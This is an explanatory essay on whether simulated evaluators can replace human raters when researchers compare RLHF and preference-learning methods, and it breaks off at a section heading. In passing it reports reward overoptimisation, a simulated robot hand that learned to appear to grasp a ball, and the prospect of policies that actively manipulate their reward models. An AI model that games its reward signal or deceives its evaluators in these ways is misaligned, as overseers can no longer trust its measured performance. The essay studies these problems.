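# Can simulated evaluators replace human raters in tests of alignment methods?

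## How simulated evaluators are built and what they replace

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the system to produce behaviour the second model predicts people will prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, and calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

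Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so much of the research on alignment methods replaces human raters with simulated evaluators, which are programs or models that supply the ratings or preferences a person would otherwise give. Researchers use them to compare training methods or study how training goes wrong. Whether the results hold for real people is a question of external validity, the extent to which a result found in one setting holds in another. The answer depends a good deal on what goes into the simulated evaluator.

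### Training from pairwise preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. The network being trained, called the policy, takes in observations and outputs an action. After the policy has acted for a while, contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and say which clip they prefer. They can also call a tie. If they cannot compare the two clips, they say so, and the pair is excluded from the data.

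A reward model learns from these answers, called preference labels, to score any output. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy by trial and error so that its behaviour scores higher. The changed policy produces new clips, contractors compare them, and the cycle repeats. Each comparison took the contractors three to five seconds, and a whole task took between thirty minutes and five hours of human time.

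The parts are the same with a language model, where the policy is the model and its behaviour is the response it writes to a prompt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies the two common ways to use the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays unchanged. It writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest reward-model score is used. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy's parameters over many rounds to favour responses that score well. Both methods search for high scores, and some outputs score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. If the search goes far enough, it reaches overoptimisation, the stage at which the reward-model score keeps rising while the true score falls.

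To learn scores from comparisons, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability that a rater picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. If the scores were 12 and 11, the probability would still be 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely each is to win. Reward-model scores therefore have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues had to recentre each of their reward models to give the untrained policy an average score of zero before comparing the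 models.

Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so repeated choices of B pull the two scores together or reverse their order.

A tired contractor can press the wrong button on even the easiest pair, but the formula implies that errors vanish as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however wide the gap.

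The reward model therefore already includes a simple model of the rater, in which each output has a hidden score and the rater is more likely to choose the output with the higher score. A simulator uses the same model to generate choices. It scores the outputs with a chosen function, computes the probability of each choice, draws one at random with that probability, and records it as if a person had made it. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) describes a preference simulator of this kind that uses an existing reward model as the scoring function.

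### Many evaluators from one function

Studies often need several evaluators, because real ratings come from many people who disagree. The usual approach is to start from one scoring function and vary it. In general form:

rating by evaluator i of output x = f(x) + b_i(x) + noise

Here f is the shared latent function, the scoring function from which all simulated evaluators in a study are derived. b_i(x) is the bias of evaluator i, which can depend on the output, and the noise is a new random draw each time. When evaluators compare outputs instead of rating them, the noise usually comes from sampling their choices from a Bradley-Terry model.

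In a hypothetical example with no noise, three evaluators are built from the same f. Evaluator 1 reports f unchanged, Evaluator 2 adds two points for long answers, and Evaluator 3 is strict and subtracts two points from every answer.

| Output | f(x) | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, accurate | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| B: long, slightly less accurate | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
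| C: short, poor | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Order | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |

Evaluator 3's strictness doesn't affect pairwise comparisons, because it leaves the differences between ratings unchanged. Evaluator 2's preference for length does affect them, lowering the probability of choosing A over B from 73% to 27% under the Bradley-Terry model. Averaging the three evaluators' ratings gives A 6.3 and B 6.0. This restores the order under f, so the average of this seemingly diverse panel looks trustworthy.

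If f itself overrates confident answers that are wrong, all three evaluators have the same fault. This is the common error, the part of the simulated evaluators' departure from human judgment that they all share. Evaluator 2's two points for length are individual error, the part of one evaluator's departure that the others do not share. Averaging over more evaluators reduces the individual error but not the common error.

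The same algebra also describes evaluators that nobody derived from a single function. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five language models grade one another's answers, and wrote each grade as a panel average plus an offset for the judge plus several kinds of noise. The offsets sum to zero by definition, so any bias that all five judges share ends up in the panel average, as Zhu and colleagues point out. On the MT-Bench question set, the judge Qwen 2.5 7B gave Gemini 3 Flash's answers an average of 8.02 out of 10, and the judge Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 8.68. Qwen also gave its own answers 8.02, but Claude gave them 5.99. No single constant for each judge could produce both pairs of scores, so b_i has to depend on x.

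Four constructions account for most of the simulated evaluators in the literature, and they differ mainly in where f comes from.

The oldest kind of simulated evaluator is the scripted teacher, which prefers whichever behaviour scores higher on a task's programmed reward. Robot simulations and video games come with such a reward (distance walked, points won), so f is already available. Christiano and colleagues used a scripted teacher, which they called a synthetic oracle, alongside their human contractors. On the robotics tasks, they compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted ones. On some tasks, training on human feedback even beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They suggest that people's answers may have produced a reward that rose more smoothly as the learner improved. An error-free scripted teacher therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how useful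 human feedback can be.

Open-ended text has no programmed reward. One option is to replace humans with a gold reward model, a fixed reward model treated as the truth in an experiment. Gao and colleagues used a large one, trained on human labels, to label the data for smaller proxy reward models. Another option is a pool of prompted language models. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 13 prompted annotators and flipped a quarter of their answers at random. In such a pool, whatever the models' judgments have in common serves as f. Because nobody specifies f directly, it takes an experiment to find out how much the judgments have in common.

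The last way to build a simulated evaluator is to program in a bias set by one number. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses a "suggestibility" score to set how much reward a model gets for agreeing with a user's wrong sum. A single number can also control reliability. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score the helpfulness of texts from 0 to 1, then multiplies the scores by a "rationality" constant β before applying the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0 the simulated annotator chooses at random. It picks a perfect text over a worthless one only 73% of the time at β = 1, and almost always at β = 10.

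### A teacher with faults: B-Pref

The most widely copied simulated evaluator in robotics research comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of preference-learning algorithms. Lee and colleagues simulated the evaluator because real human input is too slow for testing one candidate algorithm after another, and because nobody has access to a human's reward function, so there is nothing exact to score the trained agent against. Earlier work had avoided both problems by using a scripted teacher that made no errors. Lee and colleagues thought that was unrealistic, so they added faults to the teacher one at a time.

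An invented example with two three-step clips can illustrate the whole model. In the first clip, the robot earns a reward of 5 on the first step and nothing afterwards. In the second, it earns nothing until the last step, when it earns 4.5.

The deterministic rule adds up the reward in each clip and always selects the clip with the larger total. Here it selects the first clip, which totals 5, over the other, which totals 4.5.

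The stochastic version replaces certainty with a Bradley-Terry choice:

P(first preferred) = exp(β R1) / (exp(β R1) + exp(β R2))

R1 and R2 are the clips' reward totals, and β is again the rationality constant. With β = 1, the evaluator picks the first clip 62% of the time. With β = 0, it picks each clip half the time, and as β grows without limit, its choices approach the deterministic rule.

A viewer may remember the end of a clip better than its beginning. To simulate this short-sightedness, Lee and colleagues multiply each step's reward by γ once for every step that follows it, then add up the results. With γ = 0.9, the first step's reward in a three-step clip is multiplied by 0.81 and the last step's is unchanged. The first clip's total drops to 4.05 while the second's stays at 4.5, so the simulated evaluator now prefers the second clip.

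Two more settings let the teacher decline to choose. It first checks whether even the better clip earns less than a skip threshold. If so, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful. It then calls a tie if the totals differ by less than an equality threshold. Otherwise, it draws a choice and, with probability ε, reverses it to simulate a person pressing the wrong button.

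Lee and colleagues tested algorithms against six teachers, five of which change one thing about the oracle.

| Teacher | What changes | Answer to the example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | nothing | first clip, always |
| Stoc | β = 1 | first clip, 62% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | first clip, 90% of the time |
| Skip | skip threshold above zero | none, if the threshold exceeds 5 |
| Equal | equality threshold above zero | a tie, if the threshold exceeds 0.5 |
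| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | second clip, always |

The two algorithms tested did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong labels. On the hardest walking task, which used a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. Lee and colleagues concede that any single fault may not match real human behaviour, but note that users can combine several.

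Of the six teachers, only Myopic has its own b_i(x) in the general formula, meaning that it steadily favours different behaviour from f. Stoc and Mistake add noise around f, while Skip and Equal withhold or soften some answers. None of the six favours a quality that the programmed reward leaves out, such as a natural-looking gait. The scoring has the same limit. B-Pref divides the true reward an agent collects by the true reward collected by an agent trained directly on it. Because f determines both the labels and the scores, the benchmark cannot show whether f departs from what people want.

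The design has spread anyway. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) describes teams of 100 simulated annotators for each task, all generated by varying B-Pref's stochastic teacher around a single reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five of B-Pref's faults. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* goes further, interpreting the randomness of a Bradley-Terry draw mainly as differences among raters, so that training on the simulator amounts to training on a pool of people. That seems too generous, because the draws are independent from one question to the next, so no rater in the pool has a consistent preference, such as a dislike of long answers, that differs from f.

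The pattern of errors also matters, even when f stays the same. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used the Mistake teacher, which errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, and designed an algorithm of the same name that filters out suspicious labels and clearly outperformed its rivals. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the errors depend on what the teacher sees, for instance by adding more errors when two clips look alike. RIME did much worse in some of these settings, and algorithms with no filter outperformed it in most of them. On one walking task, however, errors tied to the force of the robot's movements were easier to filter than uniform ones. The tasks and the reward were the same kind as before, and a different assumption about how teachers err was enough to change the ranking of the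 algorithms.

### Four things a simulation might reproduce

"The simulation is realistic" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

Replacing human raters can mean that absolute scores carry over, so that a policy that beats a baseline in 55% of simulated comparisons would also beat it in about 55% of human ones. This is a demanding claim, and many studies don't need it.

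It can mean that the method ranking (the order in which competing training methods finish under a given evaluator) carries over. Evaluator 3 in the table above gets every ranking right even though all its absolute scores are wrong. Dubois and colleagues say that AlpacaFarm is meant to analyse methods, not to train a good model on simulated data, and they count the simulator a success if its rankings correlate with human ones.

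A third possible meaning is that a qualitative effect carries over from simulated evaluators to people. Gao and colleagues studied how the true score rises and then falls as optimisation continues, so the shape of the curve mattered more than its height. Shi and colleagues checked such an effect on people in a small test. Their interface breaks long answers into separate claims before the rater compares them. With simulated annotators, every version of the interface beat plain reading at low values of β, where the annotators were least reliable. The effect also appeared when they tested 160 people. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and the gain was 6.4 points when they excluded raters who were fully certain. The interface also added 18 seconds to each comparison, which the simulation could not show because its annotators had no reading time.

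The last and hardest case is generalisation to real raters, in which the trained policy would satisfy people whose judgments were not used in training. This requires f to resemble what those people want and the b_i to resemble how they differ. Early attempts to simulate particular people suggest that this is still far off. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that simulations of individual evaluators matched the real person's verdicts between 39% and 66% of the time on helpfulness, and between 38% and 57% on harmlessness. Evaluators could also answer "neutral", so 50% is not the right baseline. The people who were easy to simulate had clear preferences close to the consensus. Among the ten people who did both tasks, how easy someone was to simulate on one task did not correlate significantly with how easy they were to simulate on the other.

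There are three main views on what work with simulated evaluators shows about training with real people. The first is that simulators are good enough for comparing methods, because a simulator can be wrong about quality in many ways and still rank the methods correctly. The second is that simulation can reveal a method's failures but can't establish that the method works. A method that breaks under a mild, known fault has a real problem, but passing the test only shows that a method can handle the faults someone thought to program. The third is that the approach starts from a false premise, because human judgment doesn't follow a single function that a simulator could copy.

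## The view that simulated evaluators suffice for comparing methods

On this view, a simulated evaluator only has to rank training methods as people would. Suppose a lab is choosing between methods A and B. Let h be the average score people would give a method's outputs, f the average score from the shared latent function, and c the common error, so that f = h + c. Then

h(A) − h(B) = [f(A) − f(B)] − [c(A) − c(B)]

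A simulator can be used to compare two methods, A and B, if it is wrong about both to a similar degree. If it overrates both by two points, the errors cancel and the simulated gap equals the human one. If A leads by 0.3 in simulation, people would still prefer A unless the simulator's errors favour A by 0.3 or more. The lab can then train again on human labels, using the winning method, before it releases anything.

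### What a known truth makes measurable

The other argument for simulated evaluators is the cost of human labels. Gao and colleagues point out that estimating a preference probability accurately takes many labels, that the effects of interest are small, and that fitting a curve requires many such estimates. For a single point on a curve, estimating a win rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 comparisons.

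A gold reward model makes such measurements much faster. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating all 12.5 million answers and scoring them with a proxy and a gold reward model took about 700 hours of high-end processor time. A person rating one answer a minute would need about a century of full-time work to rate them all. Human raters could save time by rating only the answers that the proxy selected, but they would have to start again with each new proxy.

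Knowing the true scores also lets researchers see where a proxy goes wrong. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the responses that a policy wrote over the course of training and separated those that resembled the proxy's training data from those that didn't. They counted a response as unfamiliar if it contained a word or word fragment that, according to their model of that data, would never appear at that point. The proxy agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time on pairs of familiar responses, but only 58.10% of the time on unfamiliar ones, which is not far above chance. The share of unfamiliar responses grew as training continued. With human raters, the researchers would have had to collect new labels throughout training, and Dai and colleagues say that most studies of overoptimisation use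 a gold model for this reason.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these studies. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies because these did little better than chance. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored them, and the response with the higher score was always labeled as preferred. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to test the proxies. They also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

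They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on individual questions are this erratic, and a clear trend appears only in the average over many questions.

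To plot that trend, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard they had optimised. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling, it follows directly from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat. Ten samples give 1.4 nats and a thousand give 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R follows two different laws:

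best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the proxy's size and the amount of training data. Roughly, a describes how fast the true score rises at first, and b how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The second law cannot hold very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

Each law has a peak, which marks the point where a developer should stop. For best-of-n sampling, R = ad − bd², so the slope is a − 2bd. Setting this to zero gives

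d = a/2b, with a peak score of a²/4b

One caption in the paper calls a/2b the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when

log d = a/b − 1, with a peak score of b times d

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling (values invented for illustration), the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

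| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.249 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.250 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

For reinforcement learning, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48, where log d = 2 and d = 7.4, or 55 nats. If b were 0.15 instead, the peak would be at log d = 3, or d = 20. Underestimating b by 0.05 would therefore nearly triple the distance at which training appears safe. This is a good reason to want more precise measurements than human labels can cheaply provide.

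The most impressive part of the study is a prediction, because a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many datasets after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new scores accurately. With the constants in the table, scores would not decline at all up to n = 1,000, so the law would have predicted a fall that nobody had yet observed. The reinforcement learning law also extrapolated well from small distances to larger ones, but this was a weaker test because they had not fixed its form in advance.

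The laws and the gold scores behind them let Gao and colleagues compare training choices:

- Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size.
- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.
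- Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so the penalty did no more than stopping early would. They warn that this could depend on the training settings.

The penalty is a good example of the first view's value, because a researcher who could see only the proxy score would have counted the penalty as an improvement.

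The reinforcement learning law can also be used to predict the score of a method that Gao and colleagues did not run. Suppose a developer collects fresh labels and retrains the proxy k times, covering a distance of d/k in each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add across rounds, the total score is k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)), which is higher than the single-round score by b d log k. Fresh labels thus reduce the loss from the b term and do not change the a term. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, and say both assumptions need testing.

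### What the design leaves out

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their setup is that its gold labels are correct by definition. Real raters introduce a second source of overoptimisation, because they sometimes choose an output that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand, from the work of Christiano and colleagues, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

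A simulated evaluator's errors can distort rankings as well as absolute scores. The case for simulation requires the simulator to be wrong about both methods to a similar degree, but methods often differ in how strongly they optimise for high scores. The one that optimises more strongly will find more outputs that merely look good, so the simulator will overrate it more. Comparisons are safer when the two methods optimise about equally strongly and produce similar outputs.

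A second limit is that reward models may be substantially correlated. In this study, the gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold model and a proxy overrate the same outputs, a policy that exploits the flaw raises both scores, and the gold score keeps rising after human approval has started to fall. The experiment would then underestimate overoptimisation.

Finally, Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, because their models were not capable enough to try. They warn that the laws may no longer hold for models that are capable enough. Developers now train policies far more capable than a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, so this warning is more relevant than it was in 2022.

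### Adding noise and data

Coste and colleagues kept the same design but added label noise. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, so a gold model that never errs is too consistent to represent them. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model from AlpacaFarm and ran each experiment twice, once with clean labels and once with a quarter of the labels reversed. Two raters who each err independently on a quarter of pairs agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them, which is within the human range.

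The method under test replaced the single proxy with an ensemble of five proxies trained on the same data from different random starting points. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the five scores. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

Suppose the five proxies score a flawed answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and a sound answer 3 each time. The flawed answer ranks higher by mean score, 3.4 to 3, but the sound answer ranks higher by lowest score, 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts the sound answer ahead, because the flawed answer's variance of 7.84 lowers its score to −0.52 while the sound answer's stays at 3.

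With clean labels, all three rules prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. With noisy labels, the mean no longer did, but the two cautious rules still prevented it and raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single proxy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which considerably reduced its performance.

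Noise therefore exposed a weakness that clean labels had hidden, and that weakness was worth fixing. But randomly reversing labels does not favour any particular kind of answer. It makes the gold model's preferences harder to learn without making them any more or less human, so c(A) − c(B) does not change. The five proxies also do not protect against a mistake they all make, a risk that Dai and colleagues raise for unfamiliar responses.

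The newest extension deals with the amount of training data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, start from a simple mathematical model in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve. They prove that the gain in true score cannot exceed roughly

σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

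Here σ is the spread of true scores, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(pM) limits the gain. Once K exceeds log(pM), more optimisation yields no further gain unless the developer collects more data.

They tested the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose in line with √(log M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of its variation, or about 95% to 96% when 33.6% of the labels were randomly reversed. M and √M fitted much worse, but log M fitted about as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

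Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises √(log M) by less than 3%. Detecting an effect that small with human raters would be extremely expensive, and the first view is most persuasive for questions like this. Coste and colleagues also support it by reproducing the rise and fall of the gold score with openly available models, since a pattern that recurs under different gold models is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. However, all of these gold models are neural networks, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

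### Is a bigger simulator a better stand-in?

Another way to strengthen the design is to make the simulator much larger than the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, trained policies with 9 billion parameters on choices from a reward model. The reward model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger language model, and trained on real human feedback.

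They compared four ways of collecting and using these choices:

- Offline training collects every choice first, using responses from the starting policy.
- Periodic training stops every 400 batches, then retrains on all the choices so far.
- Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts.
- Information-directed exploration does the same, but writes sixteen responses to each prompt and asks about the pair on which 100 small networks disagree most.

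Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extend both methods' curves and project that exploration with a million choices would match offline training with a billion.

They argue that the simulator's choices are more complex than anything the policies do, because the simulator is much larger. They say this makes the results more likely to carry over to people, who may also be more complex than language models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, an earlier paper from the same group, gives a similar reason for choosing a simulator larger than the model that learns from it.

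The argument is partly right. If a proxy could represent the simulator's preferences exactly, enough data would let it learn them exactly, and overoptimisation would disappear. A proxy may not be able to represent human preferences exactly, so an experiment in which it could become perfect would be too easy. Using a simulator larger than the proxy removes that particular advantage.

But a complex simulator doesn't necessarily resemble people. A huge neural network with random weights has extremely complex preferences that match no one's, while in arithmetic the one-line rule "prefer the correct answer" is a good model of what people want. Making the simulator bigger ensures that the proxy will mispredict some of its preferences, but not that the proxy would make the same mistakes about people's. Asghari and colleagues could better argue for resemblance by pointing out that their simulator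 learned from human feedback. That is a more direct reason to expect some resemblance, and it would apply to a small simulator too.

As in B-Pref, the final scores come from the same source as the training labels, so they cannot test whether the simulator resembles human raters. The simulator also selects which version of the offline policy enters the comparison. The 10-fold gain is good evidence that information-directed exploration learns this simulator's preferences faster. Whether it would learn human preferences faster depends partly on how people answer the questions it selects. If raters are careless or inconsistent on the pairs where the 100 networks disagree, the system will learn less from each of their answers than it did from the simulator's.

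In a study of creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On pairs it had not seen, the gold model agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used the gold model to label data for two kinds of smaller judge, one that gives a verdict immediately and one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train policies, the immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold model in seven of eight settings.

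Raychev and colleagues then had a larger evaluator, with 235 billion parameters, compare outputs from two of the eight settings. It preferred the policy trained by the immediate judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 63%. This would cast doubt on the seven-to-one result if the larger evaluator were more reliable, but it is hard to say which evaluator to trust. The smaller one had learned from readers' votes and the larger one had not, the two used different instructions, and 80 comparisons are too few to decide the matter.

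Raychev and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the original result. The gold model also gives immediate verdicts, and it belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges. If the gold model and the immediate judges share preferences that come from the model family and the verdict format, the gold model will overrate the policies those judges train, and c(A) will exceed c(B). They did not test this, but they found that in one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by the immediate judge opened with the same line, and the gold rating was still high. An evaluator that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, and neither can a human rater who sees only one pair.

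### Replacing people as a change of population

Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, defends simulation in a different way, by asking when replacing people with personas leaves the rules of the comparison unchanged. The personas are language models prompted with descriptions of people, such as their survey answers. The paper considers advertising and similar fields, where companies normally test ideas on real customers.

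In Kang's model, a method submits an output, such as an advertisement. The benchmark draws evaluators from a population, asks each for a response and combines the responses into one score. The method can then revise its output and try again. Kang imposes two conditions:

- Aggregate-only observation: the method sees the combined score and nothing else, so it never learns how individual evaluators voted or who they were.
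- Method-blind evaluation: the distribution of scores depends only on the output submitted, and not on which method produced it or what happened in earlier rounds.

Kang proves that if both conditions hold, replacing people with personas is "just panel change". The information available to the method does not distinguish this swap from moving the experiment from New York to Jakarta. The converse is also true, so if either condition fails, the swap may change more than the population.

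The proof uses a single function Q, which gives the probability of each score for each output. Under the two conditions, everything a method can learn comes from Q. People and personas each have their own Q, and Kang constructs two imaginary populations that answer the same questionnaire and produce exactly these two functions. Kang admits that the theorem looks almost tautological, but says it is valuable because it gives benchmark designers two conditions they can check.

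A small example shows why the first condition matters. Two evaluators vote yes or no, and the score is 1 if they disagree. In one population, each evaluator votes yes to output 0 with probability 0.1 and to output 1 with probability 0.4. In the other, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The chance of disagreement is 18% for output 0 and 48% for output 1 in both populations, so a method that sees only the scores cannot tell them apart. A method that also sees the votes could submit output 0 first, then output 1 if the first evaluator voted yes and output 0 again otherwise. Its chance of scoring 1 in the second round would be 21% with the first population and 45% with the second, even though both populations score each output identically on average.

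A gold reward model that sees only a prompt and a response easily meets the second condition, perhaps more easily than people do, since human ratings can shift when text is labelled as AI-written. But the condition covers only information from outside the output. Kang notes that if the text itself reveals its origin, an evaluator may reward or punish it for that without violating the condition. The family resemblance that worries Raychev and colleagues would affect scores through the text, so their gold model could favour one method and still count as method-blind.

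The theorem does not guarantee that the two populations rank methods alike. Kang says that human and persona scores need not match, and that checking whether they correlate would neither confirm nor refute the claim. The imaginary populations in the proof can have any preferences. For example, if people score two methods 7 and 6 out of 10, a panel of personas that always subtracts the human score from 10 will give them 3 and 4. This panel satisfies both conditions even though it reverses every human ranking.

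A defender of simulation can reply that human studies have the same problem, because a ranking from raters in New York may not hold in Jakarta. That is a fair point, but there is already a good deal of evidence about what people in different cities have in common. The case for personas needs its own evidence, such as the rank correlations with human raters that Dubois and colleagues report for AlpacaFarm.

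Kang also works out how many evaluations a benchmark needs to tell two outputs apart. If their average scores differ by Δ and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, let κ = Δ²/2σ². To keep the chance of picking the wrong output below δ, it is enough to evaluate each one L times, where

L ≥ (2/κ) log(1/δ)

With a difference of 0.2, a standard deviation of 1 and a 5% chance of error, κ is 0.02 and L is 300. Kang applies the rule to eight simulated advertising campaigns and reports that they require 20 to 565 evaluations, with an average of 204, which appears to support an earlier study's choice of 200 personas. But those figures match the formula only with base-10 logarithms, and the derivation requires natural ones. With natural logarithms, the range is 46 to about 1,300 and the average is about 470.

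Even the corrected rule measures only how reliably a benchmark recovers the preferences of its own population. Adding personas to the panel that reverses human scores would make the wrong ranking more certain.

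## The view that simulation can expose failures but not certify success

People who hold the second view agree that a simulator can rank methods wrongly, as Kang's panel of contrary personas does. But they trust a simulation more when it indicates that a method fails than when it indicates that the method succeeds.

Most simulated raters answer every question, never get tired, and judge the last pair by the same standard as the first. If a training method fails even with raters like these, it will probably fail with people, who are harder to learn from. A success shows only that the mechanism can work.

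Failing a simulated test can be much stronger evidence than passing one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all proposed methods would work with people, and an easy simulator passes 95% of those and 60% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, a method that passes has a 61% chance of working with people, not much higher than the 50% chance it had before the test. A method that fails has only an 11% chance.

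Now suppose the simulator is harsher than people. It passes only half of the methods that would work and a tenth of those that would not.

| Simulator | Chance of working after a pass | Chance of working after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easier than people | 61% | 11% |
| Harsher than people | 83% | 36% |

A harsh simulator reverses the asymmetry, because passing is strong evidence that a method will work with people, while failing is only fairly weak evidence that it won't. The argument therefore assumes that people are at least as hard to learn from as the simulator in every respect that matters to the method, and that their extra faults can only make things worse. Both assumptions have exceptions in robotics, where human feedback sometimes worked better than the true reward, and B-Pref's Skip teacher was more useful than its Oracle on one walking task.

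Simulated raters can also be harsher simply by giving lower scores. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares the scores that language models and human annotators gave to debate speeches. Some models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but strong models tended to give lower scores than the annotators did. Uniform strictness would not change a ranking, as with Evaluator 3, but it would matter to a researcher who had set a pass mark.

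False failures are also harder to detect than false successes. If a method succeeds in simulation, someone eventually tests it on people and finds out whether the simulation was wrong. But few researchers will pay for a human study of a method that failed in simulation.

### Weak models in place of limited people

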